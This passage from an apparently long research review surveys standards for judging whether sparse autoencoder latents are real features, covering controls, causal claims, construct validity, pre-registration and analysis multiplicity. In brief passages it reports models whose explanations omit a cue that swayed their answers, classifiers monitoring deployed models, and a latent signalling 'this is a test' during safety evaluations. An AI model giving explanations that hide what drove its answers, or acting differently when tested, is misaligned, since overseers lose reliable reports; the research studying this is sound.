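For the positive control, Chanin used the 16,384 known features of SynthSAEBench. Chanin tested 35 trained SAEs of varying design and sparsity, plus a perfect one built directly from the 4,096 most common features. A good test should give higher scores to SAEs whose directions match the true features more closely. Probing mostly did so, with rank correlations between 0.48 and 0.87 for features that the SAEs had the capacity to learn. But with 16 latents, almost every SAE scored above 0.99 on single features, so the test could no longer identify the better ones.

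The last two tests in the table did much worse. The first removes latents associated with an irrelevant attribute, such as gender, and measures how much this reduces a biased classifier's reliance on that attribute. The usual version removes ten latents, and the perfect SAE scored lower on it than 11 of the 35 trained ones. When Chanin removed 500 latents, the better SAEs tended to score lower, with a correlation of −0.64. The second test measures whether removing latents for one class, such as a profession, harms the classifier for that class more than classifiers for related ones. Its usual score barely correlated with how well an SAE's directions matched the true features.

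With 500 latents removed, scores on both tests also fell as SAEs on Gemma 2 trained for longer, even though both tests had distinguished the original SAE from the damaged ones. A test can therefore pass a negative control and still be unreliable for comparing SAEs that work.

Random variation in the tests makes small differences hard to interpret. Chanin ran each test five times on the same SAE and calculated how far apart two single scores must be for the difference to be reliable. For probing with one latent, that threshold was 0.035. The gap between Korznikov and colleagues' fully trained SAE and their best restricted one was 0.029. They averaged over three runs, which reduces this noise, but a researcher with one run of each could not reliably tell them apart. When Chanin compared four similar Matryoshka designs, only 7 of 34 measures clearly distinguished them, and 4 of those 7 measured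 reconstruction.

### Evidence about a single latent

A metric that fails a negative control gives high scores too often when there is nothing learned to find. The strength of a high score as evidence that a latent reflects something learned depends on how much more often learned latents reach that score than unlearned ones do. Suppose a researcher thinks a latent is as likely to be learned as not, and good descriptions are available for 90% of learned latents and 80% of latents from a random network. Finding a good description then raises the probability that the latent reflects something learned from 50% to only 53%.

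A stricter test can be more informative, even though fewer real features pass it. Suppose the researcher requires both a good description and activity on many different tokens, and that 40% of learned latents pass but only 10% of those from a random network. Passing raises the probability that a latent is learned from 50% to 80%. Failing lowers it only to 40%, because most learned latents fail too.

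A metric that fails a control is faulty, but the failure is not evidence against the latents the metric scored. Heap and colleagues say their result does not imply that SAEs on trained models fail to learn meaningful features, and Korznikov and colleagues describe theirs as a criticism of evaluation methods. Both papers mainly compare average scores, and two very different sets of latents can have the same average. A latent for the token "Stark" and one for economic development may have equally accurate descriptions, but only the second is hard to find in a random network.

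The control also affects some kinds of evidence more than others. A network with entirely random weights would still receive a consistent vector for each Arabic character, so an SAE might find a latent for Arabic characters with a good description. But the network's output would be meaningless, so there would be no reason to expect that latent to make Arabic text more likely. The Arabic latent that Bricken and colleagues studied does make the model more likely to predict Arabic text, so their case for it does not depend only on evidence that a random network could also supply.

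## Standards proposed for accepting a feature

A latent can pass a well-controlled test without the result supporting what researchers claim about it. Several proposals therefore set out what evidence such claims need. They draw on causal inference, the philosophy of science and psychology, and a claim that meets one proposal's standard may not meet another's.

### The causal ladder

Joshi and colleagues sort claims using a scheme from Judea Pearl, who distinguished three levels, or rungs, of causal question. Evidence from one rung does not support a claim on a higher one. For a language model that processes reviews, the questions about sentiment would be:

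| Rung | Question | Quantity to estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Association | Can sentiment be read from the activations? | Share of new reviews that a classifier labels correctly |
| Intervention | Does changing that reading change the output? | Average change in the probability of "positive" over a set of reviews |
| Counterfactual | Would the output on this review have been different with another reading? | The output on that review after the change |

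In one illustration, a simple classifier identifies sentiment from the activations of layer 12 with 92% accuracy. This supports the claim that sentiment can be decoded from layer 12, but not the claim that the model represents sentiment there, because later layers may not use the information.

Joshi and colleagues ask researchers to state the estimand, the exact quantity they want to know, and the equivalence class, the set of explanations that fit their evidence equally well. Suppose a test set contains 50 positive film reviews and 50 negative restaurant reviews. A direction for sentiment and a direction for topic would both classify every review correctly, so the two explanations would belong to the same equivalence class. If the researcher adds 20 negative film reviews, the topic direction classifies only 100 of the 120 reviews (83%) correctly, which distinguishes it from the sentiment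 direction.

The ladder of standards applies to claims about latents more than to the latents themselves. The claim that a latent's description predicts when it is active requires only evidence of association. The claim that ablating the latent changes the verb requires an intervention. The claim that the latent is the model's number feature also requires evidence against other latents or directions that could play the same role.

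The top rung, which concerns counterfactuals, is harder to apply. Joshi and colleagues argue that ordinary activation patching does not reach it, because a counterfactual claim also needs a model of what stays fixed. This is a serious obstacle in medicine, where nobody can give the same patient both treatments at the same moment. Researchers can, however, rerun a network on the same review with one activation changed, and everything before the edit stays exactly as it was. That seems to settle the counterfactual about the activation, but to settle the one about sentiment, a researcher would first have to know which change in the activations amounts to a change in sentiment. Joshi and colleagues list when patching and counterfactual reasoning coincide as an open problem.

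They also checked how often published claims go beyond their evidence, using Claude Opus 4.5 to extract 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers and compare each claim's wording with the method behind it. About 53% could be read as causally stronger than the method supports. For 12%, the gap was two rungs, as when researchers report that a classifier succeeded by saying the model "encodes" something.

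The result depends on how one reads phrases such as "encodes" and "the circuit". The coding rules treated them as claims on the top rung, although many researchers use them loosely. Excluding the cases that rested only on such conventions lowered the figure to 47%. Seven language models that repeated the coding agreed only moderately, and the team checked only 43 of the claims against the original papers.

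### Disclosing assumptions

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, propose making a similar demand a publishing rule, modelled on econometrics. Anyone making a causal claim would have to say so, name the strategy that supports it, list its assumptions, test at least one, and explain how the conclusion would change if those assumptions failed.

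They list four assumptions for SAEs: the dictionary recovers the network's own directions rather than an arbitrary rotation of them, its features have no smaller parts, each feature stands for a single concept, and together the features include everything causally relevant.

Listing the assumptions is useful partly because a claim about one latent doesn't need all of them. A latent could represent whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural even if the dictionary missed thousands of other features, or if a larger dictionary would split the latent into finer ones. But the claim still has to address the rotation problem, since a rotated direction could mix grammatical number with something else.

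Lin and Liu examined ten papers and found that none had a section on such assumptions. Five used a score such as faithfulness as causal support without saying what would justify that use. One person coded the papers, which were not a random sample. A second audit, of 30 papers, also found no such sections, but its two coders used only titles, abstracts and publication details, so they would have missed a section in the body of a paper.

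### Explanatory virtues

Researchers who have stated their assumptions still need a way to choose between explanations. Ayonrinde and Jaburi propose choosing by explanatory virtues, which are properties they think make an explanation more likely to be true. In their companion paper, they say an explanation qualifies only if it is about the model itself, refers to real entities inside it, traces causes step by step and makes testable predictions. Requiring real entities doesn't help decide whether a latent is a feature, because whether the latent is a real entity is the point in dispute. The causal requirement does rule out descriptions that only predict when a latent is active.

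Among explanations that qualify, they give most weight to simplicity, fruitfulness and being hard to vary. An explanation is fruitful if it gives high probability to data that were not available when someone proposed it. Another virtue, co-explanation, measures how much better an explanation accounts for observations together than separately:

co-explanation = log [P(all observations) / (P(observation 1) × P(observation 2) × …)]

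Each probability is conditional on the explanation being true. In the earlier chemistry example, two neurons were each active on 17% of tokens and both were active on 7.3%. When both are active on a token, the shared-cause explanation has a co-explanation of log₂(0.073 / 0.17²), or about 1.3 bits, while an explanation that treats the neurons as independent has a co-explanation of zero.

Co-explanation captures the appeal of postulating a feature, but it can't show that the feature exists. Any explanation that gives the same probabilities gets the same score, including one in which the neurons influence each other directly. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also cite a warning from Wojtowicz and DeDeo that conspiracy theories do unusually well on co-explanation, because they connect many unrelated facts through one hidden cause.

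An explanation is hard to vary if small changes make it worse. Ayonrinde and Jaburi define this as being at a local maximum of:

log accuracy − complexity

Whether a longer description is better than a shorter one depends on how much data the researcher has. Suppose a researcher changes the description "Arabic script" to "Arabic script except the prefix al-", and stating the exception takes 20 bits. If the exception improves the fit to a small sample by 5 bits, the shorter description is better. On a sample ten times as large, the exception would improve the fit by about 50 bits, and the longer description would be better.

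Ayonrinde and Jaburi rate SAE explanations as testable but only moderately hard to vary. Some latents have little effect on the model's output, so their strengths are in effect free parameters. Researchers can also enlarge a dictionary, or let more latents be active at once, without an independent reason. SAE explanations rarely appeal to general laws about networks, so on this view, cataloguing features may not explain how any of them arose.

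The virtues are hard to measure even with formulas. One of Ayonrinde and Jaburi's measures of simplicity is the length of the shortest program that produces the data, which no general procedure can calculate. The number of entities in an explanation depends on what counts as one entity. To calculate the probability of activations given an English description, someone has to turn the description into numerical predictions, and a different translation would give a different score. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's own ratings of interpretability methods use a three-grade rubric and so rely on judgement.

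Compact proofs come closest to avoiding this problem. Researchers use an explanation to prove a lower limit on a model's accuracy, and a better explanation should allow a tighter limit or a shorter calculation. Nobody yet knows how to get informative proofs for models much larger than those studied so far. The method also evaluates an explanation of a whole behaviour, so it would support a single latent only if including that latent improved the proof.

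### Construct validity

Psychologists have dealt with a similar problem for longer, since they measure unobservable traits using noisy questions that relate to those traits only indirectly. In their 1955 paper on construct validity, which Kearns cites for the idea, Cronbach and Meehl argued that a trait gets its scientific meaning from a network of predicted relations with other traits and with observable behaviour. A test is valid to the extent that its scores fit those predictions. In 1959, Campbell and Fiske added two kinds of evidence that psychologists still look for. Convergent evidence shows that different measures of the same trait agree, and discriminant evidence shows that a measure does not simply track something else.

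If a latent is thought to represent whether the subject of a sentence is plural, a researcher could look for convergent evidence by comparing its strength with the output of a classifier trained on labelled nouns, and with the model's activation along a direction found by interchange interventions. Unlike the SAE, neither method optimizes for sparsity.

Discriminant evidence requires cases that separate grammatical number from whatever usually accompanies it. Most English plurals end in "s", so a latent for that letter would also appear to track number in a random sample of nouns. A number latent should be active on "children" and not on "bus", while a spelling latent should do the reverse.

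The network of predictions would also include how an interchange intervention affects the verb, even after an intervening clause. Williams and colleagues recommend examining where a model fails, since different mechanisms produce different errors. If a model wrongly continues "the key to the cabinets" with "are", the latent should be more active on that phrase than on similar ones that the model continues correctly.

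To avoid mistaking model size for an ability in benchmark scores, Kearns built a statistical model that treated size as a separate variable influencing the abilities behind the scores. This model fitted the data more parsimoniously and predicted scores on unfamiliar benchmarks better. A researcher studying a latent feature could likewise account for word frequency, spelling and position in the text before interpreting what remains.

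Researchers can gather plenty of convergent evidence for an unnamed latent, because they can check whether several methods pick out the same inputs without saying what those inputs share. Discriminant evidence is harder to get, because they have to rule out named alternatives, such as spelling, length or topic, one at a time.

Construct validity also allows researchers to keep a latent after a prediction fails. Cronbach and Meehl allowed that the measure or the network of relations might be wrong, or that the experiment might have been a poor test. A determined researcher can therefore defend a favourite latent for a long time.

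### Saying in advance what would refute a claim

One remedy is to set the conditions for failure before looking at the results. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) sets numerical thresholds for its claims about small transformers. If a claim misses its threshold, researchers can't replace it with a weaker one without saying so. The paper credits this rule with several of its findings, including that a popular shortcut for estimating the effect of an intervention ranked effects in the wrong direction late in training.

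A threshold is only as good as the comparison behind it. Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, therefore pairs each result with a control that keeps the rest of the procedure as similar as possible but removes the identity of the variable:

specificity = effect of the intervention − effect of the matched control

Eftekharizadeh tested whether a model's explanation of its answer draws on what caused the answer. The prompts were multiple-choice questions with a sentence saying that an expert had chosen a wrong option. This cue raised the rate of choosing that option by 64 to 68 percentage points in three models. But three of the four models tested mentioned the cue in at most 1.8% of their explanations. These omissions do not show whether the cue influenced the explanations internally.

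Eftekharizadeh then looked for a direction that encoded which option was in the cue. In the strongest case, the recovered direction accounted for 95% of the variance in its target. In all three seeds, editing the activations along this direction changed the model's next-token predictions during the explanation more than editing along a random direction with matched geometry. By the usual standards, this would be good evidence that the explanation uses the cue.

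As a stricter control, Eftekharizadeh fitted another direction with the same procedure but scrambled the cue labels, so the direction could not carry the right identity. Editing along it produced 61–76% of the original effect. Most of the effect therefore came from the fitting procedure, and the random direction had not revealed this.

Under Eftekharizadeh's rules, failing such a control means only that the claim is "not established", because the model might use the cue through another direction or layer. Passing is not enough to establish the claim either. A fourth model passed on one measure, but the real and control edits differed in size, which might explain the result. The rules also require researchers to choose the layer before seeing any intervention effects and to analyse the final test data only once.

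These rules also apply to single latents, with some changes. An SAE learns its latents without labels, so shuffling the labels would not change its dictionary. But a researcher who searches 16,384 latents for the one that best tracks plural subjects has used labels to choose it. The matching control would repeat the search with shuffled labels, ablate the latent it selects and compare the effect with that of ablating the original latent. An unnamed latent may have no labels to shuffle, but the researcher can still specify in advance which texts to use, how large an effect to require and which other latents will serve as comparisons.

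### Claims that change with the analysis

Even a carefully registered claim may depend on settings that another researcher would have chosen differently. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) measured how much this matters for circuits. The European Union's AI Act requires companies to document how high-risk systems reach decisions, and Mahale asked whether two competent analysts using the same tool would file compatible accounts.

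Mahale studied GPT-2 Small on the earlier task with Mary and John, varying seven choices, including how to estimate a component's importance, what to replace ablated activations with and how to score a circuit. All the options came from published work. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a usable circuit. Mahale then used a fixed rule to turn each circuit into a short statement about which layers dominate and how many components take part.

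Two randomly chosen analyses produced different statements 73.2% of the time. The most common statement, describing a large circuit mainly in early layers, came from 41% of the analyses, and the next most common, describing a small circuit mainly in late layers, came from 28%. The typical pair of circuits shared 4% of their connections.

Having all analysts use the same measure to score circuits reduced disagreement, but they still disagreed 59.4% of the time. When Mahale removed circuit size from the statement and compared only circuits of equal size, they disagreed about which layers were dominant 27.1% of the time. Random circuits of equal size disagreed 38% of the time, so the method does find something beyond chance. The analysis covers only one model and one task, and one scoring measure supplied 52% of the usable circuits. Some of the disagreement may also come from published settings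 that are poor.

The 73% figure does not apply directly to features, because a circuit analysis chooses many connections at once, while a claim about one latent concerns a single direction and its strengths. But the claim about a latent also depends on choices, such as dictionary size, the sparsity rule, the text, and whether ablation sets the latent to zero or to its average.

The threshold for success is another such choice. In *When can an interpretability claim be trusted?*, Tajfar and Tajfar (2026) trained small dictionaries on artificial data with known features and counted a feature as recovered if its cosine with the nearest latent reached a standard threshold. Across three seeds, 55% of the features changed status, while the average cosine changed by at most 0.0054. Individual changes can cancel out in the average, for example if one cosine falls from 0.85 to 0.75 and another rises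 by the same amount.

Tajfar and Tajfar also derive guarantees that a feature recovered in one dictionary will be recovered in another. If every latent direction of length 1 in the first dictionary has a counterpart within a distance of 0.05 in the second, ignoring sign, then a feature whose best cosine was 0.90 in the first must have one of at least 0.85 in the second, so it would pass a threshold of 0.80 in both. In practice, dictionaries from different seeds were too far apart for the guarantees to be useful for any feature. Tajfar and Tajfar used AI systems to draft the proofs, and no other mathematician has verified them, though the bound in this example follows from elementary geometry.

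A researcher can avoid much of this instability by reporting the cosine or effect size under every reasonable setting, not just whether it passed the cut-off. Another analyst who preferred different settings would still find an effect that keeps its sign and rough size throughout, but not one that appears only with a particular dictionary and cut-off.

### Accepting a feature because it is useful

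The pragmatic standard avoids most of these disputes by judging a latent on whether it helps with a task. In 2025, Nanda and colleagues proposed judging interpretability by proxy tasks, which are measurable tasks chosen so that success on them would mean progress towards a real goal. A latent would need to do better than the available alternatives, but it would not need a name, a unique direction or a place in a theory.

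This standard has the advantage that a method can clearly fail, by losing to a simple competitor, whereas reconstruction and description scores can look good even when the method has produced nothing useful. Ayonrinde and Jaburi treat usefulness as a form of fruitfulness, because a task that played no part in finding the latent tests it on new data.

SAEs have often failed to beat simpler methods. Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on SAE latents and found no consistent advantage over simple baselines, even where latents might be expected to help, such as with scarce or mislabelled data. Simpler methods have also done better at steering. Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave SAE research lower priority in 2025 after disappointing results on practical tasks, and Nanda, who leads the team, later argued for the pragmatic approach more generally.

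These losses are evidence against SAEs as tools for finding concepts that researchers can already name and label. As with steering, they are weaker evidence about whether a latent is a feature. A classifier trained on raw activations can also use information that the SAE fails to reconstruct.

SAEs have a better record when researchers do not know what they are looking for. Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025) used them to generate hypotheses about text, for example about what makes people click on a headline. The SAE supplies candidate properties, a language model describes the ones that predict the outcome, and the researchers test those descriptions on new examples. Labelled baselines can't easily compete, because researchers can't label a property they haven't thought of. Success in the headline example supports a claim about headlines and readers, whether or not the network that produced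 the activations used the latent.

Joshi and colleagues object that success on a proxy task is informative only if it depends on something that will still hold elsewhere. A detector of harmful requests might succeed because the harmful requests in its test set are rude, and then miss polite ones. Joshi and colleagues cite the failure of SAE classifiers on shifted data as an example, and argue that the training data did not determine which latents should generalise. A pragmatist can reply by testing on polite requests too. This works for failures that someone has anticipated, but knowing why the detector works helps with the rest.

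The amount of explanation needed depends on the claim. In 2026, Kramár and colleagues studied classifiers that monitor a deployed model. Joshi and colleagues praise them for reporting how well the monitor performs without making claims about mechanism. An AI company that cites a latent in a system card, the safety report published with a new model, usually claims more. If the company reports that a latent labelled "this is a test" was active during a safety evaluation, it has evidence of association. If suppressing the latent makes the model behave worse, the behaviour is sensitive to that edit. To conclude that the model behaved well because it recognised the test, the company would also need to make comparable edits to other latents and have evidence that the label is right.

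### One invented latent under all the standards

In this invented example, an SAE with 16,384 latents, trained on a middle layer of a language model, contains a latent that is active on 0.3% of tokens. The examples that activate it most strongly seem to have nothing in common, and the best automatic description is barely better than guessing. The researchers start with tests that don't require naming the latent.

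| Invented result | Claim it would license | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Removing the latent raises reconstruction error by 8% where it is active | It helps summarise the activations | Another dictionary might do as well without it |
| After seeing 15 examples, people pick the activating snippet from a pair 81% of the time, compared with 56% for latents from random networks | It follows a recognisable pattern that depends on training | The network may not use the pattern |
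| Eight of ten other SAEs, of two designs, contain a match with similar effects | It does not depend on one seed or one design | Both designs may favour the same artefact |
| Ablating it lowers the log probability of the next token by 0.30, compared with 0.12 for equally large edits to other latents | The output is specifically sensitive to it on these texts | What it represents, and whether the effect extends to other texts |

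At this point the researchers have good grounds for saying that the network's output depends on an unnamed feature, but they know nothing yet about what the feature represents. A researcher who insists on a human description would reject the feature, although the claim about its effect is already acceptable on the causal ladder.

Reading longer passages, the researchers notice that the word "either" usually comes shortly before the active tokens and that "or" has not yet appeared. The short snippets had often cut off the "either". They predict that setting the latent to its usual active strength in sentences where it is inactive will make "or" more likely. Before testing, they decide to drop the idea if "or" becomes more likely in fewer than 60% of 200 new sentences, and the test finds that it does in 34%.

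The description "waiting for 'or'" has failed, but the effect of ablation still holds. Discriminant tests suggest that the description failed because the latent is also active between "both" and "and", where ablating it makes "and" less likely and does not affect "or". The researchers now propose that the latent marks an unfinished pair and that something else encodes which word will complete it. Since they thought of this after seeing the results, they need to test it on new sentences with a new threshold. They predict that ablation will lower the probability of the correct second word in both constructions. It does so in 83% of 200 new sentences, compared with 31% for matched edits to other latents.

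This supports the claim that the latent helps the model complete paired constructions of these two kinds. Claiming that the model has no other means of completing them would require evidence that no other latents help or can replace this one. If the result holds in 22 of 24 reasonable combinations of dictionary size, ablation method and scoring measure, the choice of settings is unlikely to explain it, and the researchers should report the two exceptions.

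Finally, they use the latent in a grammar checker that looks for a missing "or" or "and", and the checker does no better than a classifier trained on the raw activations. Under the pragmatic standard, they have no reason to use the latent for that task, but this result doesn't affect the evidence that the network uses it.
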